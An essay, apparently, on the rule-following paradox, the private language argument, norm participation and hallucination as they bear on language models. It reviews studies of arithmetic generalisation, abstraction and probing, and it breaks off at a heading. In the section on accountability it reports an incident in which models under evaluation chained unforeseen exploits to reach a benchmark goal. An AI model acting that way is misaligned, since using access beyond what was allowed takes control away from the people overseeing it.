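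The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a disagreement about whether people can have dispositions to add numbers too large for them ever to add. Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though we could never get it there, so people may have such dispositions too. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be unchanged on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she could become world champion.

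The other difficulty is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say he is adding badly. But if his dispositions determine what he means, by "plus" he means an operation for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake.

Counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested, doesn't rule out Smith's mistakes, because he forgets to carry even then. Defining normal conditions as those in which he carries correctly would rule them out, but it assumes that he means addition, which the account was supposed to explain.

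A language model's probabilities are dispositions in this sense. Suppose that after "68 + 57 =" one model gives 125 a probability of 0.9 and 115, the result of forgetting to carry, a probability of 0.1, while another model reverses these probabilities. The probabilities describe how often each model will output each answer, but they don't show that 115 is the mistake. Calibration doesn't provide a standard of correctness either, because measuring it requires someone to decide which answers are right.

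A model's dispositions are also finite, because it can take in only a limited number of tokens. An operation that differs from addition only for numbers too long to fit in the input would give the same answer as addition for every sum the model could be asked to do.

### Truth or proper use

So far, "correct" has meant giving the sum. Philosophers disagree about what "correct" means for the use of words in general. Boghossian holds that if "green" means green, the word applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. On this view, a word is used correctly when it is true of the thing it is applied to. Others, such as Indrek Reiland, hold that a word is used correctly when the use accords with its meaning, even if the resulting statement is false.

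An output can meet the standard of fact without meeting the standard of linguistic convention, and vice versa. "Lyon is the capital of France" is false, but a person who says it may be using every word properly. Someone who thinks "capital" means a country's largest city says something true when he says "Paris is the capital of France", but he has misunderstood the word. His misunderstanding shows when he says that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

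If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, that answer alone doesn't show the cause of the error. If the model also gives Istanbul for Turkey and Auckland for New Zealand, it may be treating "capital" as "largest city". If it gets those two capitals right, the error is more likely to concern Australia. Further questions can therefore make one explanation more likely, but the sceptic can always construct a meaning that fits all the answers so far.

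Philosophers also dispute whether meaning creates any obligation. Critics, including Hattiangadi, accept that "green" is true only of green things but deny that its meaning gives anyone a reason to speak truly. A liar who describes a blue car as green still uses the word with its ordinary meaning. If the critics are right, the sceptic's second demand is too strong. The first demand remains, because something still has to determine which things the word is true of.

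The critics' view seems to fit models well. The meaning of "capital" and the facts about Australia make Canberra the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and Sydney a wrong one. Whether a model should output the right answer depends on the task, since someone writing a multiple-choice quiz may ask for plausible wrong answers.

### Training text as a record of use

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a model's training text as the finite record in Kripke's argument. Suppose that every sum in the text involves numbers below 57. Take one model that computes plus and another that computes quus, and let them be identical in all other respects. They give the same probability to every passage in the text, so

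$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_{\text{plus}}) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p_{\text{quus}})$$

Training that depends only on the loss doesn't favor either model. Testing them on new sums doesn't distinguish them if those sums also use numbers below 57. Adding "60 + 60 = 120" to the text would rule out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition above 60.

The sceptic claims that no amount of text makes one way of continuing the right one. A birthday missing from the training text is a different problem, because the person was born on some date and a larger text might contain it.

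Training is more likely to produce some models than others, even when their loss is the same. The design of the network and the training method favour some ways of extending the training data to new cases, which is called *inductive bias*. The philosopher David Lewis gave a similar answer to Kripke's puzzle about what people mean. He argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition because adding, unlike quadding, means doing the same thing when the numbers get big.

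Boghossian objects that it is unclear what makes one mathematical function more natural than another. Moreover, a bias towards simple operations might explain why a network learned plus, but it would not make plus the correct reading of the text, because engineers who wanted quus could build in a different bias.

Barman and colleagues also consider *learning in the limit*, in which a learner keeps revising its hypothesis as evidence arrives. To judge whether every number in an endless sequence is positive, the learner can assume that they all are until it meets one that isn't, so it changes its verdict at most once. But this works only if "positive" keeps the same meaning throughout the sequence, which the sceptic would also question.

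### Adding longer numbers

The sceptical argument leaves open how a particular network will go on, which is something one can test. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six small models on addition, usually with 50,000 examples, and then gave them longer numbers. An answer counted only if every digit was right:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Right within that length | Right 1–2 digits beyond | Right 3–4 digits beyond |
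|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

Three of the six models were nearly perfect up to the length they were trained on, but all six failed almost completely just beyond it. Someone who has learned to add six-digit numbers on paper can usually add seven-digit numbers too, though they would make more mistakes with ten digits.

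The researchers then tried several remedies. Special encodings gave the models more direct information about the size and digits of each number. With these, all six were right at least 97 per cent of the time on numbers no longer than those they were trained on, and 27 to 73 per cent of the time on numbers one or two digits longer. The best result on numbers three or four digits longer was 10 per cent.

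Marking each digit with its column worked better, raising Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0 to 34 per cent at three or four digits beyond, even though the marks contained no instructions for carrying. At least part of the original failure therefore came from how the model lined up the digits.

Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Giving it a rule, to scan from left to right until it found a counterexample, improved its accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. In a separate experiment, training small models on the intermediate steps of this procedure delayed the collapse to longer sequences but did not prevent it.

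The collapse is evidence that these models did not learn a general procedure for addition, or could not apply it to longer numbers. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, their tests do not fully separate failures of addition from failures to represent long numbers. They also present the collapse as what the plus/quus problem predicts, which goes too far because nothing about what a network will do follows from the sceptic's argument. The argument would apply equally to a network that added perfectly at every length anyone tried.

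### Correct answers without the rule

Further tests asked whether a model could state a general rule and apply it to new cases, which Barman and colleagues call *abstraction*. They used 214 pairs of school word problems and ten models. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as

$$f(a,b,c,d) = (a - b - c)\,d$$

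and then use its own formula on a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem of each pair directly, as in an ordinary test, with 91.6 and 90.2 per cent right. When they had to derive a formula from the first problem and apply it to the second, the larger model got 86.9 per cent right and the smaller one 72.0 per cent, so the gap grew from 1.4 to 14.9 percentage points.

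Qwen3-32B's score on the formula task fell to 43.5 per cent with 13-digit quantities. Much of that drop seems to come from the arithmetic, since the model got only 36.4 per cent right when it solved the same problems directly.

In a geometry test, the prompt gave the model a rule and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether three points lay on a line. Half the correct answers were "yes", so a model could get about half the questions right by guessing. OLMo-2-32B answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 62 per cent correctly, but OLMo's working was sound for only 18 per cent of the questions, compared with nearly 62 per cent for Qwen.

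In the test of *recursion*, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results, the models received instructions for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with 5-digit numbers to 39 per cent with 35-digit ones, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. Even with 5-digit numbers, Qwen gave correct steps for only 24 of its 90 correct sums.

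In its written steps for 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen recorded every digit of the result as 0 and arrived at 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. That answer conformed to the rule of addition, but it evidently did not come from those steps.

These results don't extend to frontier systems. The largest models tested, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, are much weaker than the systems that produced the mathematics of October 2026. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's *thinking* mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and gave the models no tools. They acknowledge that tools may extend the range over which a model succeeds. A model that can run a program could add two 35-digit numbers exactly, and its answer would then depend on the program.

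### Rules for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow unfamiliar rules from a description alone. They set out to refute the strong claim that models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce superficial patterns in their training text. They described invented languages without example outputs, and ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with thinking on and off.

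One experiment gave models prompts listing letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while another presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story when the prompt asked for English, and 57 per cent when it asked for the new language. GPT-4o's use of the pairs therefore depended on what the prompt said to do with them. The Llama base model showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

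Counting rare letter pairs is a weak test of whether a model followed a rule, because nonsense could score well. The translation tasks are more informative because they had an answer key. In one task, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, while "-jx" marked the present in the first and the past in the second. A model that copied the endings would change the tense of every verb. Each translation had to satisfy about 15 such requirements, and all the models' translations came closer to the key than random strings did.

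A harder version used mostly numbers and punctuation marks, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking on had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally matched the key exactly. The next best was GPT-4o, at 0.06. Qwen3 with thinking off did no better than GPT-4o, so the tests that Barman and colleagues ran with thinking off may understate what the same models can do.

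Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown only that some models can sometimes form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, not that they understand it as people do. That claim is well supported. It is also compatible with the failures on long sums, because a model may apply a new rule to a short passage but fail to keep applying it over a long calculation. Neither result resolves the sceptic's objection, because even a perfect translation would also fit some deviant rule that differs from the intended one only in the next sentence.

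### The same problem for people

Kripke's argument was originally about people. Everyone who has learned to add has done only finitely many sums, so if the argument shows that a model's past use doesn't settle what the model means, it shows the same for the model's users. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn adds that a whole community's dispositions are finite too, so its members could all agree and still fit a quus-like rule. The argument therefore can't by itself show that models lack something people have.

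Tanswell and Berg (2025) use the rule-following paradox to argue that proofs generated by language models cannot give properly mathematical justification, even after a computer or a person has checked them. The paradox also applies to human proofs, so their conclusion requires some further difference between models and mathematicians.

Kripke's own answer appeals to a community whose members correct one another. Barman and colleagues distinguish people, who remain open to correction, from a model under test, which is compared with a fixed list of past judgements. That difference may be important, but it concerns the practice around the speaker, not the finite record of past use.

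Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. If following a rule always required interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, without end. *Philosophical Investigations* concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what people do. Someone who follows a signpost normally just goes the way it points, as others customarily do. If this is right, the paradox does not threaten people's rules, but it remains an open question whether a model's training gives it anything comparable.

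Researchers can investigate empirically what a network has learned without first answering the sceptic. Barman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they studied did arithmetic with a collection of rough methods instead of one general procedure. This helps explain why a model might fail on unfamiliar sums. If researchers instead found a circuit that added column by column and carried correctly, they would have good reason to expect correct answers on longer numbers.

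Even that circuit would not determine which answers are correct. Wittgenstein points out that a machine's movements can seem fixed in advance because we forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. If part of the circuit misfired and the model answered 115, the circuit's workings would explain that answer as fully as they explain 125 at other times, so we would have to know what the circuit is for to call 115 a malfunction.

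Coelho Mollo and Millière's account suggests that the circuit is for adding, because training kept it for producing correct sums. But training included only numbers up to a certain length, so the same history also fits the claim that the circuit is for computing some version of quus, a function that matches addition on those numbers but differs from it on longer ones.

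## Who applies the standard of correctness, the model or its users?

For 115 to count as a malfunction when the problem is 68 + 57, someone or something has to compare it with the correct sum, 125, and treat the difference as a mistake. The user of a pocket calculator does this. It is less obvious who applies the standard to a language model's answer, because the model may output "You're right, that was a mistake" and then give a better one.

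Philosophers disagree about whether a language model applies a standard of correctness itself or only produces text that people judge. Much of the debate starts from Wittgenstein's argument against a language that only one person could understand.

### The diary and the newspaper

*Philosophical Investigations* asks whether there could be a *private language*, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. A diary in a secret code wouldn't count, because someone could in principle break the code.

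In §258 Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" whenever he has it. He can't define "S" in other words, because then other people could understand it. Instead, as he writes "S", he concentrates on the sensation, as if pointing to it inwardly. This is supposed to give "S" a meaning, so that he can use it correctly next time.

The next day he has a sensation and judges that it is S again. If "S" just means the kind of sensation he is having now, his judgment cannot be wrong. Wittgenstein writes that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concludes that we can't talk about "correct" here. If "S" means the kind of sensation he named yesterday, something other than today's impression must settle which kind that was, and the story includes nothing that could settle it.

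In an earlier remark, §202, Wittgenstein gives the principle behind this, that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. If someone could follow a rule privately, in his sense, the two would be the same.

The diarist cannot confirm one memory by checking it against another. In §265 Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and pictures a page of the timetable. The picture helps only because there is a real timetable that it may or may not match. The diarist has no equivalent of the timetable, so comparing memories is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

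In §270 the diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. "S" now has a use, because he can tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising, and the instrument can show that he is wrong. But other people can understand that use too. Whether the sensation was really the same each time no longer matters.

### Disputes about the argument

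The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of these passages is controversial. On an older reading, the problem is that the diarist's memory might fail and he could never find out. Critics replied that memory can fail for public words too, so the argument would also rule out ordinary language. The encyclopedia rejects the older reading. On its account, the diarist never gave "S" a meaning, so he had no meaning to forget.

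Commentators also disagree about whether language needs an actual community or only the possibility of one. Their test case is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents signs for his own use. Norman Malcolm thought language must be social, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker disagreed. As a compromise, the encyclopedia suggests that a solitary language might be an exception, just as someone can play chess alone even though it is essentially a game for two. Crusoe's signs also differ from "S" in that a visitor could learn them, because he lives in a world that exists independently of his impressions.

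More recently, scholars have disputed whether Wittgenstein thought a private language was impossible or thought the phrase "private language" had no clear sense. The answer makes little difference for language models.

### What carries over to a language model

Unlike the diarist, a model learned its words from public text, and any competent speaker can notice when it misuses one. Its internal states aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense either, but are more like the diary in code, since researchers can record and change them.

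The private language argument therefore doesn't show that a model's words are meaningless or that a model cannot follow rules. The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that models do not follow rules, but he accepts that the private language argument alone doesn't establish this.

The requirement that a check depend on something other than the impression it is checking does carry over. Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't meet this requirement, just as a second copy of a newspaper can't confirm what the first one says. Asking another company's model helps, unless both models got the claim from the same source. A registry lookup or a proof checker is an independent check, like the manometer, because its result doesn't come from the model.

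### Kripke's community

Kripke argued that other people supply the independent check. He conceded to the sceptic that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus rather than quus. He then asked when people are justified in saying that she means plus, and how saying so is useful to them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that they are justified in saying that she means addition if her use agrees with theirs in enough cases. If she usually gives the sum but then answers 5, they can treat it as a slip. If she keeps giving bizarre answers, they are no longer justified.

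People benefit from this practice because they rely on one another's words. In one of Kripke's examples, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out five apples. The sale works because both use "five", "red" and "apple" in the same way. Someone like Robinson Crusoe, considered in isolation, has only his own confidence to go on, so whatever seems right to him is right.

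Blackburn objected that the same problem arises for the community, since whatever seems right to the community is right. If "green" applies to a thing just when others are inclined to call it green, they can't all be wrong. He also thought Crusoe could check his use of a sign against signs he had made earlier. Baker and Hacker, and Colin McGinn, argued that a practice requires many occasions but not many people. John McDowell and Christopher Peacocke defended the view that rule-following is communal, though McDowell rejected Kripke's scepticism. If rule-following doesn't require a community, a model's lack of full membership in one wouldn't be enough to show that it follows no rules.

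Kripke's test depends on whether a speaker's answers agree with ours, not on what goes on inside the speaker, so a model that adds reliably would seem to pass. Kripke remarked that if we think of Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. People could do the same with a model, but they would still be the ones applying the criteria, whereas an ordinary member of a community also judges other speakers.

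### Commitments and entitlements

The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this mutual judging. In an example from David Schlangen's *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), you look past a friend and say "There is a tiger". You have committed yourself to there being a tiger and to whatever follows from that, such as there being an animal. Your friend can ask how you know. If you had a clear view of a tiger, you are *entitled* to the claim. If the animal turns out to be an oversized tabby cat, you have to take the claim back.

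Brandom calls this tracking of commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*. Speakers keep score on one another. On this view, understanding a claim means knowing what it commits someone to and what would entitle them to it. Someone who makes a lucky guess therefore makes a true claim without being entitled to it.

### The case that only people keep score

Fenoglio argues that a model's outputs enter this game but that only people play it. Three conditions define what Fenoglio calls *asymmetric communication*:

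1. **Correctness.** Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness.
2. **Accountability.** Only people bear the commitments and answer for the consequences.
3. **Uptake.** An output has no standing as a claim until a person takes it up.

Suppose a model drafts a hospital leaflet that contains the wrong dose of a drug. An editor may catch the mistake, but if the hospital prints the leaflet with the mistake in it, the hospital is responsible. On this view, a draft that nobody reads does not count as telling anyone anything.

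Fenoglio argues that training on human ratings doesn't make a model a participant, because the model learns to produce what raters preferred without taking on their reasons. Greater capability doesn't make it a participant either, though it makes the model easier to mistake for one. On this view, messages between models count as communication only if people interpret them at some stage.

The condition about accountability has the most support. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face reported a security incident in which models under evaluation had chained unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal. Fenoglio points out that people temporarily lost control, but responsibility did not pass to the models. People had chosen the goal and set the permissions, and human institutions had to answer for the breach.

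The condition about correctness is less convincing, because Lean rejects an invalid proof even if nobody is watching. Fenoglio could reply that people built Lean and chose to rely on it. But then any check that people arranged would count as human enforcement, including a model's own review of its draft before a user sees it. The condition would no longer help much in identifying who does the checking.

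Enforcing a standard is also different from making an answer right. The package "dotenv-vault-lite" was missing from npm whether or not anyone checked. Fenoglio accepts that human communities can settle on errors, which would be impossible if correctness were whatever they enforced.

### A criterion that no behaviour can meet

Some models can partly predict their own behaviour or report on their internal states. Fenoglio doesn't count this as evidence that they have commitments: "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". On this view, having commitments means occupying a position in which others can challenge your claims, penalise you and withdraw your entitlements. A model's behaviour can't prove that it occupies this position, just as driving well can't prove that someone has a licence.

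This means that no new capability can count against the argument, so a model's failures can't count in its favour either. People also can't use the criterion to predict which errors a model will make or whether it will correct them, so they need other evidence to decide how far to rely on the model.

The conclusion is also partly about human institutions. People might one day give an artificial system a recognised position, for instance by requiring it to pay compensation for false claims from funds set aside in its name. The model might then meet the criterion without any change to the model itself. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this, and rules out only that a model could gain the position through its abilities alone.

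People would still need grounds for granting or refusing a model the position. Drivers get licences by passing tests, and a model's behaviour would surely be part of the evidence too. Fenoglio's criterion separates having the position from deserving it, but most of the disagreement about models is over what they would have to do to deserve it.

### Taking part in norms

Schlangen's account, which distinguishes *norm conformance* from *norm participation*, is easier to test. An image-captioning system that outputs "tiger" for the right pictures conforms to a norm. A person can also participate in the norm. She can defend her choice of word, for example by pointing out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, or challenge the norm itself by asking who says people should talk this way.

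Schlangen argues that this activity is what grounds language, so adding pictures or video to a model's training would not be enough. ("Grounds" here means neither a link to a thing nor support from evidence. It concerns a community whose members hold one another to standards.)

Such corrections are a routine part of conversation. Schlangen cites a 1986 study in which about half of infants' attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair, and a 2015 comparison of languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Occasionally a court has to decide what a word covers, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although they are fruits in botany.

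Schlangen argues that a system could be accurate enough never to need correcting only if there were a single correct set of norms that its training data could contain. Many words have no such set. Two gardeners, for example, may both know exactly what a dandelion is and still disagree about whether it is a weed.

Schlangen wrote about the systems of 2022, such as GPT-3 and captioning programs that couldn't discuss their labels. Current assistants can give reasons for using a word, ask what a user meant and dispute a correction, so they meet part of Schlangen's description of participation, at least in their behaviour. But they can't "suffer the consequences" of what they say, so Schlangen's conclusion that the organisations deploying them must take responsibility still applies.

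The distinction is close to the one between conforming to a rule and following it. In a set of slides, Schlangen (2022) asks whether the two are the same and answers "Maybe". Schlangen adds that a norm carries an additional force, which still needs working out, and that other writers say less about the interaction between speakers.

### The case that regular use is enough

The opposing case begins with how people learn to speak. A child can't learn a first language by hearing its rules explained, because she would need a language to understand the explanation. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed that children acquire *pattern-governed behaviour* instead. People who already know the rules encourage some responses and discourage others until the child's use of words fits the pattern. She learns to call red things "red" because others enforce a rule, though she has no rule in mind.

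*Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) applies this account to chatbots, with the training algorithm replacing the adults. If following a rule means producing what it requires because it requires it, Sellars shows how the rule could explain a learner's output by way of a trainer. The account fits post-training better than pretraining, because a person rating a model's answers can reject a misused word, whereas text prediction rewards the model for copying a misuse that is common enough among writers.

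The philosopher Paul Horwich requires even less. On his theory, a word gets its meaning from the regularity that explains how people use it overall, such as a tendency to accept "That is red" when looking at a red surface. This regularity is not itself a rule about how people ought to use the word. On his view, we should apply "red" only to red things because, in general, we should believe what is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horwich also holds that individuals mean by a word whatever it means in their community.

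If regular use is enough for people, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for a model that uses a word as they do. Janović and Babič accept that one could claim an almost perfect overlap between models' and people's use of most types of words. They are more hesitant about rule-following, which they divide into three kinds. A system follows a rule *explicitly* if it knows the rule and applies it, *implicitly* if it follows the rule without knowing that it does, and only *apparently* if it just behaves as if it followed the rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity. People mostly use language without consulting explicit rules, so the question is whether models follow rules implicitly.

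Janović and Babič's main doubt concerns self-correction, the ability to act against one's first inclination when that inclination would break the rule. They say a chatbot revises its output only when someone prompts it to. In a note they suggest that the correction may have happened earlier, during training, but a child who learns a norm also learns to react when someone violates it.

This is a weak reason to exclude current models. Models that write out their reasoning often abandon a first attempt before a user sees any answer, and developers routinely use models to judge other models' work. These corrections may be unreliable, but they don't always require a user. Horwich also doubted that self-correction was necessary for following a rule.

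### Are pragmatic norms all a model needs?

*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. English speakers can use "This is a dog" to make a claim, but not "tkr br drkg", because they have conventions for using only the first string. Those conventions leave patterns in text, which a model can learn.

To support this, Gubelmann extends the story of the octopus on the telegraph cable. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus couldn't help an islander use sticks to fight off a bear. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, experts who talk about nothing but fighting off bears. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give good advice without ever having encountered a bear or a stick. The original octopus couldn't help because it hadn't heard the right conversations.

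Gubelmann appeals to Brandom, but *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Brandom's theory requires speakers who can give reasons, make commitments and be held responsible. The paper argues that people use models within such practices, but that this doesn't make the models participants. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) draws a similar contrast between Gubelmann and the philosopher John Searle. Both approach meaning through what speakers do with language, but Searle denies that a model is the kind of thing that can do what speakers do.

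The objection is fair, but much of Gubelmann's argument still holds. Gubelmann argues that the words a model generates can have their public meaning and that a model can learn the norms for using them, but doesn't claim to have shown that models understand language. Someone could accept all this and still agree with Fenoglio that only people are accountable for a model's output.

### A user corrects a word

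Suppose a user asks for a table of capitals, and the model makes the mistake imagined earlier, listing Sydney, Istanbul and Auckland. The user explains that a capital is the seat of government, not the largest city. The model apologises and changes the entries to Canberra, Ankara and Wellington. When the user asks it to add Brazil, it gives Brasília rather than São Paulo, so the correction has affected a new case as well as the three old ones.

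For Fenoglio, the user did all the judging. She noticed the misuse and decided that the new table was right, and if she prints it in a textbook, she and the publisher will be responsible for it. The model's apology isn't an admission of a mistake, because the model had never made a commitment that could fail. A defender of the use theory would say that the model's use of "capital" had departed from the community's and that the user corrected it, as a teacher corrects a child.

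In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes a position between these. A *norm-sensitive* system adjusts its output when told it has broken a norm. A *norm-responsible* speaker also recognises a claim as her own and can be held to it. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, then explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and mentions an Eiffel Tower replica with a cowboy hat. Leighton counts this as genuine participation in a conversation, but without responsibility.

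So far the model might be tracking either the meaning of "capital" or the user's wishes. The Netherlands can help separate the two because it shows that the user's definition is not quite right. Its capital is Amsterdam, but its government sits in The Hague. If she asks for the Netherlands to be added, a model that simply applies her definition will give The Hague. A model that gives Amsterdam and explains the exception has used the public standard to correct her definition, even though she had been correcting the model.

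On Schlangen's description, a model that gives a reason against the user's rule seems to be taking part in the norm. Fenoglio could answer that the user still decides whether to accept the reason. But a person corrected by another person also decides this, so it doesn't distinguish the model from a human speaker. A more important difference between the model and a human speaker is what each has at stake.

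### After the conversation ends

The user's correction is part of the text that the model receives before each later reply in that conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The model may therefore list Sydney again in a new conversation, or in another user's conversation at the same time.

Leighton argues from this kind of case that no genuine revision occurred, but that conclusion is too strong. A person with severe amnesia could understand a correction, apply it for an hour and then forget it. The forgetting would show only that the revision did not last.

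Developers can make a correction last beyond one conversation by saving a note that a program adds to the user's later conversations, or by using the exchange in further training. Leighton replies that retrieving earlier statements is not enough, because a responsible speaker treats them as commitments that constrain what she says later.

A geography teacher who found that she had been misusing the word "capital" would be expected to correct yesterday's worksheet and tell the pupils who had already copied it, as well as get the next example right. The model has no such obligation to the other people it told that Sydney is Australia's capital, and it usually has no way to reach them. If anyone has to tell them, it is the company that runs the model.

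## Is hallucination a failure of grounding?

Correcting the word "capital" fixes one conversation but doesn't explain why the model listed Sydney. Several writers attribute such errors to something language models lack, such as propositions, concern for truth, or facts shared with the user. Others say models lack grounding, which can mean either that their words aren't connected to things or that their statements aren't based on evidence.

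When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a different one. A good account of hallucination should explain these errors and make a testable prediction.

### Missing propositions

A *proposition* is what a sentence states, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" state the same proposition. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha argues that models hallucinate because they don't adequately represent propositions.

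Mácha distinguishes the *truth source problem* from the *truth representation problem*. The first is that a model's input isn't reliably marked as true. Training text contains errors, and users and search results can be wrong. The second is that models represent the meanings of tokens, but only whole propositions are true or false. Either problem could exist without the other. A model trained only on true sentences might still fail to represent them as true, and the ability to represent truths would be useless to a model that never received any.

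On this view, the invented dissertation titles come from the second problem, because the models didn't copy them from a false source. Mácha argues that a model can avoid false statements only if it can represent truth, which requires it to represent propositions. Mácha presents this ability as necessary for preventing hallucination, but not enough on its own.

The best evidence for the account comes from attempts to correct single facts. An editor can change one entry in a database without affecting the others. But when De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave Namibia as the capital of Namibia, the model became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. We would expect such side effects if the model had no separate entry for each fact.

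But storing each fact in a separate entry would not be enough to prevent hallucination. The lower bounds on errors after pretraining apply regardless of how a model stores facts. A model with a perfect entry for every fact it had learned would still produce falsehoods if its training rewarded guessing about facts it had not learned.

### Can researchers find propositions in a network?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as treating one as true or having it as a goal. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He allows a broad sense of "attitude" in which even a thermostat represents the temperature, so the project doesn't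 depend on whether models have minds.

One method he reviews is *causal tracing*. Researchers gave the model GPT-J "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring certain activity in a middle layer was the most effective way to bring "Paris" back, apart from restoring the last step before the output. When researchers adjusted that layer to produce "Rome", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

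Mácha objects that the middle layers come from post-training and that representing propositions there is a basic design flaw. The first claim is mistaken, because the middle layers are part of the network from the start and GPT-J is a base model. Mácha is right that such edits are unreliable, but Chalmers reports this too, noting that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers treats causal tracing as one imperfect method among several, so its faults don't show that models lack propositions.

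Probes test the question more directly. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for whether propositions such as "the chest contains the key" are true in the situation a text describes. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) set out to decode complete propositions, such as who has which job in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

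Chalmers describes one probe that identifies the names in a passage, another that identifies the countries, and a third that determines which name goes with which country. The third probe relies on a part of the model's activity where words that belong together have similar values. If the model contained only a blend of associated words, that probe could not distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Laura lives in Italy".

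This work counts against the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark, which Mácha sets out to defend, that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". But the work concerns what a passage says, so the probes should give the same result for Greg whether he is really a nurse or a plumber. A model can therefore represent a proposition without marking it as true, and the evidence that models have a general marker of truth is mixed.

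The two philosophers also disagree about what hallucinations imply. Chalmers suggests that a model has a true belief when it consistently gives the right answer, a false belief when it consistently gives the same wrong one, and no stable belief when its answer depends on the prompt. In reply, Mácha cites Donald Davidson's principle that we can interpret speakers only if we assume that most of what they say is true. Mácha thinks hallucinations are too common for that assumption to hold. But the highest error rates come from questions researchers chose for their difficulty. A model that invents dissertation titles may still be right about France, horses and arithmetic, which is the kind of background agreement Davidson had in mind.

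Mácha's remedy is to represent *atomic propositions* in a model's basic layer, ideally with one vector for each. "Atomic" here means that the truth of one doesn't depend on the truth of another, as in Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*. Developers could then correct one fact without disturbing the others.

This seems unlikely to work on a large scale. A space with 10,000 dimensions has room for at most 10,000 linearly independent vectors, far fewer than the number of facts a model needs. Many propositions also exclude one another. A dissertation has only one title, for example, so the propositions that assign it different titles are not independent. Mácha acknowledges that Wittgenstein abandoned atomic propositions after noticing a similar problem with degrees of a quality. Even a model built this way would lack the title of Kalai's dissertation unless someone had supplied it.

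### Indifference to truth

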